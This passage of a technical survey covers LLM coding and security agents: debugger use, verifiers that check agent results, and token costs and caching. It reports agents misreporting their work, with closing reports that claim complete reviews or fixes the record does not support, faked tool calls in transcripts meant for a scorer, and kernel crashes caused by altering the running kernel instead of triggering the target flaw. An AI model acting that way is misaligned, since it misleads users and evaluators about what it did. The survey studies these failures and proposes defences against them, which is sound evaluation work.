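The design also has limits for security work. The record describes one function call at a time, so it suits bugs in which a wrong value passes from one function to another. Xiang and colleagues expect it to be less useful for concurrency bugs, memory leaks and faults spread over many small calls. The design relies on rerunning the program, which may not repeat the call the agent selected if it behaves differently each time. The researchers saw no noticeable trouble with this on SWE-bench, where they told the agent to write small, stable test scripts. The design would be much less suited to kernel race conditions, which K-REPRO had the most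 difficulty with.

### debug-gym

A year earlier, researchers at Microsoft had reported larger gains from ordinary pdb (Yuan, Moss and colleagues, 2025). Their test environment, *debug-gym*, lets an agent view files, rewrite lines, run the tests and, optionally, use pdb. Breakpoints stay in place when the debugging session restarts, so the agent doesn't have to set them again after each edit. The agent also sees a list of its current breakpoints.

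Yuan and colleagues compared three agents. The "rewrite" agent had no debugger, the "debug" agent had pdb from the start, and the "debug(5)" agent received pdb only after five rewrite attempts, because early rewrites often fixed easy bugs and later ones achieved almost nothing. Each agent had at most 50 steps and 10 rewrites. The table shows the average share of SWE-bench Lite problems solved over three runs.

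| Model | No debugger | pdb from the start | pdb after five rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37.2% | 48.4% | 52.1% |
| o1-preview | 10.7% | 30.2% | 30.8% |
| o3-mini | 8.5% | 22.1% | 19.8% |
| GPT-4o | 19.1% | 17.2% | 23.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.4% | 4.0% | 4.8% |

In debug-gym, pdb added between 11 and 15 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while Xiang and colleagues measured a gain of less than one point for the same model. The main reason is probably that the baseline agents had different tools. The debug-gym baseline had no shell, so it could run the tests but could not write a small script to check an idea. Adding pdb let the agent evaluate any Python expression. The baseline used by Xiang and colleagues could already do this through its shell, so pdb had much less to add.

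The limit of ten rewrites also favoured the agents with pdb. Most of the models without it used their steps for rewriting and investigated little, so they could reach the limit quickly. The agents with pdb could also use steps for debugging, and their prompt encouraged them to gather information before changing anything.

Results were mixed on two other sets of problems. Pdb gave no clear benefit on Aider, a collection of 133 short programming exercises, and GPT-4o's score dropped from 76.4% to 69.7% when it had pdb from the start. Mini-nightmare consists of ten short programs with bugs that people would tend to investigate with a debugger. GPT-4o solved 40% of them with or without pdb, and 53% when it received pdb after five rewrites. Because there are only ten programs, fixing one more changes the score by ten points.

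In two runs that used pdb well, the agent checked specific values without stepping through the code. One Mini-nightmare program replaced chosen lines of a file, but changed the last line when given a line number of zero. Claude 3.7 Sonnet read the code, set a breakpoint, printed four values, removed the breakpoint and repaired the program with its first rewrite. Another program, a shopping cart, failed a test that expected a total of 10.23. The agent used pdb to check how Python rounded 10.225, then replaced the rounding method.

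Microsoft's *Debug-gym*, a summary of the project for a wider audience, attributes the modest overall results to training data that contains a lot of finished code but few records of someone setting breakpoints and deciding what to look at next. Microsoft's researchers planned to train a model specifically to gather information for repairs.

### A separate agent for debugging

Garg and Huang addressed the models' lack of practice with debuggers by moving the debugger to a subagent. The main agent sends it a failing test and a plain-language question, such as what value a variable has at a certain line. The subagent starts a debugging session, sets breakpoints, inspects variables and returns an answer with the values it saw and where it saw them. It can't edit files. The many small debugging commands stay in the subagent's context, and only the question and the answer take up space in the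 main agent's.

When Garg and Huang gave the debugging tools directly to the main agent, it hardly used them. When they provided the subagent and a prompt that strongly recommended using it, repair rates rose by more than 20% relative to the baseline for some models. GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 matched or exceeded the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5.

*InspectCoder* (2025) puts a layer of software between the agent and pdb to track the session's state. *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?* (Daxerer, Glock and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing this layer and letting the agent use pdb directly lowered its repair rate from 67.9% to 25.7%. A drop that large suggests that the agent was struggling to operate the debugger at all, not just using it inefficiently.

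### Do stronger models still need one?

Daxerer and colleagues tested whether models from late 2026 needed a debugger to locate a fault. They put 610 single-line errors into 144 short Python programs. A typical error was a plus sign where a minus should be. They also rewrote the faulty programs without changing their behaviour, for example by renaming variables or restructuring loops, so that a model could not rely on having seen the code before. They ran agents on GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Qwen 3.8 with no tools, with optional tools, and with tools they were told to use actively. The tools let an agent run test scripts or step through the program in a debugger.

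| Rewritten programs | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | Qwen 3.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults located without tools | 99.9% | 96.7% | 97.9% |
| Faults located with optional tools | 99.9% | 98.2% | 99.1% |
| Faults located with encouraged tools | 99.9% | 98.8% | 99.2% |
| Runs that used the debugger when optional | 0.2% | 0.3% | 6.2% |
| Tokens with encouraged tools, relative to none | 18.4 times | 27.0 times | 14.7 times |

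The models found nearly every fault by reading the code. When they could choose, Sol and Qwen almost always ran a test script and almost never opened the debugger, while Luna usually answered without any tool. Qwen got all of its accuracy gain from tools when they were optional, and Luna got most of its gain. Encouraging Luna to use the tools raised its accuracy by another 0.6 points but increased its average token use from 3,300 to 55,000 per run.

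These programs were an easy test, with a median of 8 to 19 lines before the researchers rewrote them. Each came with a full description of what it should do, and the agent knew that the program contained exactly one error. The results are weak evidence about faults that arise from the interaction of distant parts of a kernel.

In *Pdb or Not to Be*, Magnuson, Kitanidis and Lee (2026) tested two open-weight models, Nemotron 3 Ultra and GPT-OSS-120B, on the full repositories of SWE-bench Verified. They replaced the shell with pdb and kept the rest of the scaffold the same. The pdb agent could still run the tests and restricted Python scripts, but could not edit a file until it had used the debugger successfully. The researchers added this rule because early versions kept editing without looking at the running program. They ran each agent three times on all 500 problems.

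| Tools | Nemotron 3 Ultra | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Shell | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| pdb | 49.6% | 40.3% |
| Shell and pdb | 58.1% | 57.9% |

The shell was clearly better than pdb. Adding pdb to the shell raised the score by between one and two points, which is about the variation between repeated runs of the same agent. GPT-OSS-120B also used roughly twice as many tokens per solved problem with pdb as with the shell.

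In any single pair of runs, each agent solved some problems that the other missed, which could mean that the two tools suit different bugs. Magnuson and colleagues checked this by comparing two attempts with the shell against one attempt with each tool. If one agent solves a problem in *a* of three runs and the other in *b* of three, the estimated chance that at least one succeeds when each makes one attempt is 1 − (3 − *a*)(3 − *b*)/9. If the shell agent succeeds twice and the pdb agent once, the estimated chance is 1 − 2/9, or 78%.

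Averaged over all the problems, one attempt with each tool solved 60.3% for Nemotron and 60.0% for GPT-OSS-120B, while two attempts with the shell solved 62.7% and 64.7% respectively. Most of the apparent specialisation was random variation between runs. Single runs can be misleading, as in the pilot study, where Nemotron scored 57.0% with pdb and 55.6% with the shell. However, the gap between 57.0% and the later 49.6% is large for chance alone, so changes in the set-up may have contributed.

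Neither of the two models is among the strongest of 2026, and one or both may have had much more training with a shell than with pdb. Magnuson and colleagues cite another project, SWE-PDB, in which training improved both the models' use of pdb and their repair rates. Stronger models have even less to gain on this benchmark. Claude Opus 5 solved 97% of the same 500 problems with only a shell, so a debugger could help it solve at most 15 more, a gain of 3 points. Xiang and colleagues measured a gain of 8.8 points on a 2025 model, and they tested ADI only on models from 2024 and 2025.

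Developers still connect debuggers to agents. JetBrains' *Agentic debugging*, part of the manual for its IntelliJ IDEA code editor, explains how version 2026.2 lets outside agents such as Claude and Codex start debugging sessions, set breakpoints and inspect variables.

A debugger is probably most useful where running a quick script is hard. An agent working on a Python program can add a print statement and see the result in a second, but adding one to the kernel means rebuilding it, which takes minutes even on kGym++. Existing repair benchmarks contain few difficult cases. Only 22 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified required changes to three or more files, and only eight required changes to more than 100 lines. Magnuson and colleagues found that both agents did worse as repairs grew larger, but there were too few large repairs to show whether a debugger helps with the hardest bugs.

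## Checking whether the agent succeeded

SWE-bench scores a repair regardless of what the agent says about it. Outside a benchmark, a user first sees the agent's closing message, in which the agent often overstates what it did.

### What an agent's own report is worth

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, studied what coding agents told developers in real projects. In one conversation, a developer complained that a program kept failing because its database tables didn't exist. The agent added calls to a set-up routine and said the tables would now exist before anything needed them. The developer restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent reread the routine only after the developer objected, and found that it discarded every database instruction because each one began with a comment.

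Of 435 sampled reports, 162 (37%) contained at least one claim that the record of the work contradicted or did not support. Of 339 claims that agents withdrew after developers challenged them, 69% overstated success.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured overclaiming under controlled conditions. They asked agents running twelve different models to review sets of files, in tasks that included a security audit of a billing service, and then checked the tool calls to see which files each agent had opened. One line unique to a file was enough to count it as read. Even by this lenient standard, the agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the final report either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the missed files.

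Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. More capable models in the same family were no more honest about incomplete work. False claims are probably less common in everyday tasks, because the researchers made the file collections large after finding that simpler ones did not reliably produce such claims.

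They suspect that training rewards reports that look successful, though they did not test this. OpenAI has tried to reduce misleading reports by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete runs.

### A check the agent does not control

A *verifier* is a program that decides whether an agent's result meets a fixed standard. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CyberGym*, describe the one behind the benchmark that Lu and Chen used. In its main task, the agent receives a project's source code and a description of a known flaw, and has to produce an input that makes the program crash. The check works like this:

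1. The agent sends its input through a submission script.
2. A container that holds the flawed version runs the program on that input, with sanitizers switched on.
3. The script returns the exit code and the program's output, and the agent can revise its input and submit again.
4. To score the run, the benchmark also tries the input on the repaired version.

The agent's opinion of its own work doesn't affect its score. The third step does help the agent, though, by showing it whether an idea was right. In *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's researchers report that Claude works best when it can check its work with another tool, and that such verifiers helped it find flaws in Firefox.

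In 38 of the 200 runs that Lu and Chen studied, the agent received no feedback from running a candidate input, and all 38 failed. Cybench and EnIGMA accounted for 17 each and Codex for the other four. Of the 162 runs where the agent did get feedback, 133 (82%) succeeded.

In 38 of the 67 failed runs, the agent never tried an input. A run could succeed only by submitting an input that crashed the program, so these runs were almost bound to fail. But most of them had probably stalled earlier, so testing an input would not have saved them. The researcher who reviewed the failures attributed only 5 of the 67 to trouble with writing and submitting inputs or with using the results.

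### Success and recall

Lu and Chen scored every run by the two standards from their AVRI comparison. A run is a *success* if its input crashes the flawed version, which in practice meant a nonzero exit code or the code for a timeout. It is a match, and counts towards *recall*, only if the same input also runs normally on the repaired version.

Suppose a program averages the readings in a file, and its developers have just fixed a bug that made it read an eleventh value from a list of ten. An input that crashes the old version through this bug will run normally on the new one, and satisfies both standards. An empty file might crash both versions, because the program divides by the number of readings. That is a success without recall, because the agent has found a different bug.

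The table shows how much the two standards differed on the first ten tasks. The efficiency methods that Lu and Chen tested include AgentDiet, which shortens the agent's history, and Revelio, which suggests possible flaws in advance.

| Agent | Success | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, unaided | 80% | 50% |
| Codex with AgentDiet | 80% | 80% |
| Codex with Revelio | 100% | 60% |
| OpenCode, unaided | 100% | 80% |
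| Cybench, unaided | 50% | 30% |
| EnIGMA, unaided | 50% | 50% |

Codex found a crash in eight tasks but the intended flaw in only five. The choice of standard can also change which method looks better. Revelio beat AgentDiet by two tasks on success and lost by two on recall, although differences this small in single runs could be due to chance.

Neither standard is right for every purpose. Lu and Chen gave their agents no description of the flaw, so any genuine bug was a discovery, and they treated success as the main measure. Wang and colleagues asked for one particular flaw, so a crash somewhere else doesn't count. Their stricter rule works only if the versions before and after the repair differ by little else. They therefore searched each project's history for the exact change that stopped the original crash, and dropped cases where the developers' description of that change listed several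 fixes.

The stricter rule can also discard valuable findings. When Wang and colleagues examined inputs that still crashed the repaired version, they found at least 17 incomplete repairs and 10 previously unknown flaws. Scoring by recall alone would have counted all of these as failures.

### Checking a repair

A verifier for repairs has to establish that the flaw is gone and that everything else still works. Ben Asher and colleagues built one tool that tried to trigger the original bug again after each proposed repair, and another that ran the project's tests. They describe a repair that passes both checks as plausible, but still recommend that maintainers review it as they would any outside contribution.

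The second check, whether the repaired program still works, is harder to build. It was missing for kAgent, whose kernel repairs often stopped a crash by removing something the kernel was supposed to do. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 920 flaws in 139 projects, used a coding agent to find and run the tests that each project's developers had written. Human experts then checked that the test scripts reported an error when a test failed, and that the tests exercised the code around the flaw. At that stage they rejected 26% of the roughly 800 remaining candidates. Without this review, the benchmark would have accepted some repairs based on tests that couldn't show whether the program still worked.

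Shi and colleagues also point out weaknesses in other ways of checking repairs. One benchmark reruns a selection of inputs that did not crash the program before the repair, which tests only part of what the program does. Another compares the program's internal state with its state after the developers' own repair, so it can reject an equally good repair that works differently.

### False crashes in K-REPRO

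After each run, K-REPRO's verifier script checked that the agent had left a test program and a report, and searched the virtual machine's logs for a kernel crash. The kernels included a sanitizer, so most memory errors would appear in those logs.

Any kernel crash counted as a success, the looser of the two standards. Pu and colleagues chose it because one kernel flaw can cause several different-looking crashes, and a script can't easily tell whether two crashes share a cause. They argued that the rule was safe because the agents' test programs ran as ordinary programs and added no code to the kernel, and an ordinary program can crash the kernel only if the kernel has a flaw.

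That assumption failed because the debugger can change the kernel directly. In four runs, the agent caused the crash by using the debugger to alter the running kernel. As in the Naptime benchmark, the recorded crash was real but did not come from the intended flaw.

Pu and colleagues noticed this because, besides running the script, they read the kernel logs and tool calls for every success of the stronger configuration to confirm that each crash had occurred at the flaw in question. They counted the four runs as failures and added rules to the script to catch the same behaviour in all their other runs. The rules only catch kinds of cheating that someone has already seen, so a new kind could still get through.

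The verifier could have rejected the false crashes without any such rules by running the agent's finished test program in a fresh virtual machine with no debugger attached. Only a crash that the program itself could cause would then count. For race conditions, the verifier would have to run the program several times.

### Made-up answers

In penetration testing, a trial attack often produces information rather than a crash. Test challenges imitate this by hiding a secret text, called a *flag*, that an agent can read only after getting in. In *Hackers or Hallucinators?*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 13 open-source agent frameworks on one set of such challenges and read more than 1,500 logs by hand. Eight of the frameworks reported a made-up flag at least once.

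Most of these errors came from text that looked like a flag. One challenge had an encoded string on its home page that decoded to a joke about amateur hackers. Several frameworks decoded it, took it for the flag and stopped. Another framework had worked out the main steps of a challenge when the target displayed the framework's own test text, which was formatted like a flag, and the framework mistook it for the real one.

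In other cases the model had made no mistake. One framework ended the run when it found anything in the format of a flag in the model's text, but the model had written only a placeholder, with dots where the secret would go, and had not presented it as an answer. Peng and colleagues consider this second kind of error avoidable through better design, while the first is hard to rule out completely.

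Stronger models did not solve the problem. The frameworks normally ran on DeepSeek-V3.2, but when the researchers switched one to Claude Opus 4.6 and another to GPT-5.2, each reported a made-up flag on the challenge with the joke. Both models predate the summer of 2026, but the false claims that Smyth and colleagues recorded came from newer models.

A benchmark can catch a made-up flag by comparing it with the real one. A real penetration test has no known answer to compare against, so a framework that stops at the first plausible output may report a break-in that never happened and leave the rest of the system untested.

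### What this means for an agent's tools

An agent needs a dedicated tool for ending a run, such as Naptime's reporting tool, so that a placeholder in its reasoning can't end the run by accident. The tool should also let the agent report failure. *AgentSWE* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can build other agents, compared final reports with the record of each run. All nine unsupported reports claimed completion, while the record contradicted none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. Users can therefore mostly believe an agent that admits failure and focus their checking on claims of completion.

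Agents don't always admit failure when given the option. In the file reviews, any agent could have admitted that it had skipped files, but fewer than one in five of those with an incomplete review did. Instructions may also discourage agents from admitting failure. K-REPRO's prompt told the agent to persist until it had reproduced the bug, but nobody has tested whether this encouraged the false crashes.

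When an agent claims success, the system should test the claim and, if the test fails, let the agent keep working if it has time left. In the penetration-testing frameworks, a wrong flag ended the run, so everything the agent had learned was lost because of one misreading.

The agent also must not be able to tamper with the verifier. CyberGym-E2E lets agents work in the same environment that builds the project, as a programmer would, but prevents them from altering the test script. The record of a run needs similar protection if it will be used to judge the agent. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, into an incident in which agents expected a scorer to read their transcripts. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained faked tool calls.

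People still have to review successes that seem odd, such as a crash far from the code that the developers fixed, or a fix that only deletes a check. Software can help pick out what they should read. Yang, He and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a list of common kinds of false claim and had it compare agents' reports with records of the agents' work. It scored 93% on a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms, about 13 points higher than the same model scored with a one-sentence request.

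The work on Firefox shows how quickly human checking can become the bottleneck. When Claude reported its first flaw in the browser, one Anthropic researcher confirmed it in a separate virtual machine, and then two more did. By the time they had submitted the report, Claude had found fifty more inputs that crashed the program. Mozilla, which develops Firefox, then encouraged the team to send everything in bulk without validating each case. It received 112 reports in all, some of which had no bearing on security.

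That arrangement moved much of the checking to Mozilla, and it worked because the reports were easy to test. According to Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic's Red Team*, the bugs came with reproducible tests, and Mozilla's engineers validated the findings before releasing fixes. The Firefox team told Anthropic that a minimal test case, a detailed demonstration of the bug and a proposed fix had helped them trust the reports.

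## Cost and repeated runs

An agent uses tokens whether or not its result passes the check. The cost of a reproduced or repaired bug therefore includes the failed runs, which are often the longest. Long runs also cost more per call than short ones.

### How cost grows with the number of calls

A scaffold sends the whole conversation back to the model at every call. Suppose the fixed text (the instructions, the task and the tool descriptions) has *s* tokens, and each call adds *r* tokens, counting both what the model writes and what the tool returns. The model processes *s* tokens at call 1, *s* + *r* at call 2, and *s* + (*k* − 1)*r* at call *k*. Over *N* calls, the total input is

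*sN* + *rN*(*N* − 1)/2

because the numbers from 0 to *N* − 1 add up to *N*(*N* − 1)/2.

If *s* is 5,000 and *r* is 1,000, a run of 130 calls, about the average for K-REPRO's stronger configuration, processes 650,000 + 8,385,000 input tokens, or about 9.0 million. A run of 65 calls processes 325,000 + 2,080,000, or about 2.4 million, so halving the number of calls cuts the input by almost three quarters.

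Real runs fit the formula well. *Reducing Cost of LLM Agents with Trajectory Reduction* (Xiao, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports an average bug-repair trajectory of 48,400 tokens over 40 steps. The opening instructions took 4,400 tokens, and each step added about 1,100. With those values the formula gives 1.03 million tokens, close to the measured 1.0 million.

Every tool description is part of the fixed text, so it adds to the cost of every call even if the agent never uses the tool. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, a shell's description takes 325 tokens on several recent Claude models, while a set of web browser tools takes about 6,600. Over 130 calls, the total is about 42,000 tokens for the shell and 860,000 for the browser tools.

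### The discount for cached input

Providers charge much less for cached text, the unchanged beginning of a request that they have already processed. In the run of 130 calls, only 134,000 tokens are new when the model receives them, and the other 8.9 million are repeats.

The table shows the cost of that run at the off-peak rate in DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* and the prices in Anthropic's price list and *Claude Fable 5.2*.

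| Model | New input, per million tokens | Cached input, per million tokens | 130 calls without caching | 130 calls with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $0.66 | $0.022 | $5.96 | $0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2.00 | $0.20 | $18.07 | $2.12 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $0.20 | $36.14 | $2.45 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $0.20 | $72.28 | $3.12 |

The Claude figures include the 25% surcharge Anthropic adds when it first stores text for five minutes. None of the figures include the price of the model's output. If the model writes 300 of the 1,000 tokens added at each call, output adds $0.08 on DeepSeek V4 Pro and $1.56 on Claude Fable 5.2.

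According to Bolin, the work of running the model grows linearly with the length of the conversation when the cache is working. The cost grows somewhat faster, because cached tokens still cost money, though less than uncached ones. On DeepSeek V4 Pro, the 130-call run costs 2.9 times as much as the 65-call run with caching, and 3.8 times as much without it.

The discount depends on an exact match from the beginning of the text, so a small change near the top can remove the discount for everything after it. Bolin lists several actions that cause cache misses in Codex CLI, including changing the available tools, the model or the working folder during a conversation. An early version of Codex also missed the cache because it listed the same tools in a different order from one request to the next. When the working folder changes, Codex now adds a new message at the end instead of editing the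 earlier text.

Lumer, Nizar and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Break the Cache*, measured how much money caching saves. Their agents answered research questions by searching the web, and each session began with 10,000 tokens of instructions. In the baseline, the researchers put a unique identifier at the top of the instructions, where a developer might put the current time, so that the provider could not reuse anything. Compared with this baseline, caching cut costs by 80% with GPT-5.2, 79% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, 46% with GPT-4o and 41% with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

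Caching only the instructions saved about as much as caching the whole conversation, because the instructions made up so much of the text. This doesn't hold for long runs. In the 130-call example, the fixed text is only 7% of the input, and almost all the savings come from caching the conversation.

Stored text also expires. A 19-minute kernel build, the kind that kGym++ shortened to under three minutes, would outlast Anthropic's five-minute cache. For an agent on Claude Opus 5.5 with 100,000 tokens of context, the next call would then cost $0.50, compared with $0.02 if the cache had survived. Anthropic also offers one-hour storage at twice the normal input price for the stored text.

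### Cost per solved task

An agent with cheap runs can still be expensive to use if it rarely succeeds. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) divides the average cost of an attempt by the success rate to get the expected cost of a success. If an agent succeeds half the time and its attempts are independent, it needs two attempts on average, so each success costs twice as much as an attempt. For a task the agent can never solve, the cost is infinite. Over a benchmark, the same division gives the total spending per solved task.

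The figures that Pu and colleagues published for K-REPRO work out as follows:

| | XHigh | Medium |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs reproduced, of 100 | 56 | 47 |
| Average cost of a run | $4.02 | $4.66 |
| Average cost of a successful run | $2.49 | $2.57 |
| Average cost of a failed run | $5.96 | $6.52 |
| Average time of a successful run | 11.9 min | 18.7 min |
| Average time of a failed run | 28.8 min | 47.2 min |
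| Cost per reproduced bug | $7.18 | $9.91 |

XHigh cost less per run and succeeded more often. It made about a fifth fewer tool calls and finished sooner. Its higher reasoning setting may have reduced the number of calls, but it also used a different model.

Failed runs cost more than twice as much as successful ones and took more than twice as long. A successful run can stop once the kernel crashes, but a failed run continues, with a growing context, until the agent gives up or runs out of time. Failed runs accounted for 65% of spending on XHigh and 74% on Medium.

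A time limit can reduce spending on failed runs. K-REPRO's runs could last up to ten hours, with no limit on cost. XHigh's slowest success took 33.9 minutes and its longest failure took 70.7 minutes, so a one-hour limit would have kept all 56 successes but saved very little. A 34-minute limit would have saved more without losing a success.

Medium's failed runs had a long tail. The longest took almost five hours, and the most expensive cost $31.30, twelve times the average cost of a success. A one-hour limit would have cut these runs short, but it would also have stopped two of the 47 successes, the slower of which took 127.6 minutes.

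Limits chosen after seeing the results look better than they would on new bugs. When Pu and colleagues repeated the XHigh experiment, the average run took 22.9 minutes, 18% longer than in the original, so a limit of exactly 34 minutes might have cut off some successful runs.

The price also depends heavily on which bugs the agent is given. Pu and colleagues ran XHigh on a second set of kernel bugs, which automated fuzzing had found. K-REPRO reproduced 57 of 85 at an average of $2.19 per run, or $3.27 per reproduced bug, less than half the price on the KernelCTF set. Fuzzers tend to miss bugs that depend on timing or on a long build-up of state, so a set found by fuzzing leaves out many of the hard ones.

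They chose this set to compare K-REPRO with SyzDirect, a fuzzer that steers its trials towards the code that a patch changed. The paper on SyzDirect reports 42 successes on 100 bugs, with ten runs allowed for each. If each failure counts as 24 hours, SyzDirect needed an average of 18.9 hours per bug, and K-REPRO needed 22.5 minutes. The comparison isn't exact, because Pu and colleagues could rebuild only 85 of the 100 test kernels. But even if K-REPRO had failed on the other 15, it would have reproduced 57 of the 100 bugs.

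### The same model in three scaffolds

Differences between scaffolds can matter more than differences between bugs. In their ten-task study on CyberGym, Lu and Chen ran OpenCode, EnIGMA and Cybench with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and Codex with GPT-5.5. The table uses the looser of their two standards, under which any crash of the flawed program counts as a solved task.

| Agent | Model | Tasks solved, of 10 | Total cost | Total time | Cost per solved task |
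|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 10 | $8.58 | 1.9 hours | $0.86 |
| EnIGMA | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5 | $21.06 | 10.8 hours | $4.21 |
| Cybench | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5 | $49.34 | 13.5 hours | $9.87 |
| Codex | GPT-5.5 | 8 | $21.43 | 3.6 hours | $2.68 |

With the same model, a solved task cost eleven times as much in Cybench as in OpenCode. Ten tasks with one run each is a small sample, but the gap persisted when Lu and Chen reran the agents with each of the four added efficiency methods. Over all 50 runs per agent, OpenCode succeeded every time, Cybench 21 times and EnIGMA 19, a difference too large to be explained by chance.

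The cause is harder to establish because the scaffolds differ in many ways. OpenCode has its own file and shell tools and rejects badly formed calls before running them. Cybench extracts a command from the model's ordinary text and runs it in a container. EnIGMA provides a shell with added commands for opening and searching files, debugging and decompiling. The agents also have different instructions and handle old messages differently. Lu and Chen didn't change one of these at a time while keeping the rest fixed, so their results don't show which ones matter.

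All four test environments included GDB and three other analysis programs, so a missing debugger doesn't account for the gap. Trouble with the format of tool calls probably doesn't either. In the review of the 67 failed runs, tool calls and their format received only 5% of the blame, compared with 16% for problems with the environment and its installed software.

Lu and Chen's suggestion concerns memory. Cybench and EnIGMA use simple history truncation, in which the scaffold drops part of the old conversation to keep the context short. If that part includes a function the agent has read, the agent may have to find, read and analyse it again.

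Truncation can also raise the price of every call. Suppose a scaffold keeps the context at 50,000 tokens by dropping the oldest messages at each step. The text after the 5,000 tokens of instructions then begins at a different point each time, so the provider can't reuse its work on the other 45,000. At DeepSeek's off-peak prices, such a call costs about 3 cents. A call that keeps the full history, with 99,000 cached tokens and 1,000 new ones, costs about 0.3 cents, even though its context is twice as long.

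Codex CLI avoids most of this loss because it shortens the history, and so loses the cache, only occasionally. OpenCode's low cost is consistent with good use of the cache, but its agents also finished in a fraction of the time, so they probably did less work.

Dollar costs for a single provider can also vary for reasons unrelated to the agents. DeepSeek charges twice as much during peak hours on weekdays, which could double the cost of a run but can't explain a sixfold difference in the totals.

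### Why efficiency methods rarely paid off

Agents waste enough tokens that cutting the waste looks like an easy way to save money. Lu and Chen tested CodeGraph and three other methods. AgentDiet shortens the conversation history, Revelio gives the agent a ranked list of possible flaws in advance, and PAgent reports which parts of the program each test input reached, a measure called *coverage*.

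The researchers paired each of the 160 runs that used a method with the same agent's unaided run on the same task. In only 39 pairs (24.4%) did both runs succeed and the run with the method cost less. In another 52 pairs, both runs succeeded but the run with the method cost at least as much. Only the run with the method succeeded in 14 pairs, and only the unaided run succeeded in 21, a difference that chance could explain.

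OpenCode already solved everything cheaply, so it had the least room to improve. All four methods raised its total cost by 18% to 31%. PAgent lowered Codex's cost from $21.43 to $17.00 and raised its successes from eight to ten. However, it reduced EnIGMA's successes from five to three and raised its cost from $21.06 to $23.22.

The most common problem, in 59 of the 160 pairs, was that the method supplied information the agent couldn't use well. Revelio had this problem in all ten of its Cybench runs. Its list often described a different flaw or left out a condition needed to trigger the right one. In 38 pairs, 30 of them with PAgent, the agent never used the method's output or had no chance to. Even when an agent did receive coverage reports, they showed which code had run but not why the agent's idea about the flaw was wrong.

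Helper models also added to the cost. With Revelio, Codex's main model cost 61% as much as before, but the preparatory work brought the total to 115% of the earlier cost.

Total cost can mislead when the number of solved tasks also changes. Revelio cut Cybench's total cost for the ten tasks from $49.34 to $26.06, but Cybench solved two tasks with Revelio and five without it, so the cost per solved task rose from $9.87 to $13.03. AgentDiet made Codex 26% cheaper over all ten tasks, but 10% more expensive on the seven tasks that Codex solved both with and without AgentDiet.

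The results for AgentDiet are surprising because its developers, Xiao and colleagues, had measured consistent savings on bug repair. They read 100 trajectories and found waste in almost all of them. Test programs listed every passing test, editing tools repeated code that the agent had just written, and files that the agent had opened and ruled out stayed in the context until the end. In one case, AgentDiet cut a test report from 1,995 tokens to 259 by replacing the list of passing tests with a short note and keeping the failure.

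Xiao and colleagues first gave the agent a tool for erasing its own old results. Despite explicit instructions, even strong models of the time mostly ignored it and continued the repair. AgentDiet therefore uses a separate, cheaper model. Once a step is two steps old, this model rewrites it to remove waste if it is longer than 500 tokens. It receives only that step and its neighbours, which limits its own cost.

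AgentDiet removed 40% to 60% of the input tokens on 200 Python problems and 300 problems in seven other languages, and total cost fell by 21% to 36%. The share of problems solved never changed by more than two percentage points. Cost fell by less than input tokens did because the helper model cost 5% to 12% of the original bill, output tokens cost the same as before, and each rewritten step made the provider reprocess everything after it at full price.

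Whether such a rewrite saves money depends on the size of the cache discount. Suppose it removes 1,700 tokens, 30 calls remain, and 2,000 tokens follow the changed step. Later calls then read 51,000 fewer cached tokens in total, but the 2,000 tokens are billed again at full price. If cached text is ten times cheaper than new text, the rewrite saves the equivalent of 5,100 full-price tokens and adds 1,800. If cached text is thirty times cheaper, as on DeepSeek, the rewrite saves 1,700 and adds about 1,900, so it loses money even before the cost of the helper is included.

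This may partly explain why AgentDiet raised OpenCode's costs in Lu and Chen's experiments, although they did not test this explanation. On their second set of 20 tasks, AgentDiet more than doubled OpenCode's cost, from $4.38 to $10.12, and OpenCode solved one fewer task. Codex's cost rose from $132.65 to $176.67. Falling prices for cached text have made AgentDiet, a method from 2025, less useful, and they will do the same to other methods that shorten the history.

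Xiao and colleagues also tested a much cruder approach, and the results complicate the case against truncation. In a trial on 100 problems, a scaffold that deleted every long result after two more steps solved 58, compared with 65 for the ordinary agent, and took 14% more steps. Each run cost 34% less, and the cost per solved problem fell by 27%, compared with 22% for AgentDiet in the same trial. The agents evidently coped with losing old results, as they could read a file again when they needed it. Finding a flaw may depend more than repairing a known bug on remembering details from many files, so the same deletion could do more harm in Lu and Chen's tasks.

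### What a repeated run adds

Running an agent again is the simplest way to solve more tasks. Pu and colleagues ran XHigh a second time on all 100 kernel bugs with identical settings. It reproduced 52 bugs, down from 56. Eleven bugs were reproduced only in the first run and seven only in the second. Because 18 outcomes changed between identical runs, the drop of four means little, and so would a similar difference between two toolsets.

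The totals varied less between runs than the results for individual bugs, and the average cost changed by less than 5%. XHigh reproduced 45 bugs both times and 63 at least once. The researchers then kept rerunning the bugs that had failed both times. A third attempt reproduced one more and later attempts reproduced none, for a total of 64.

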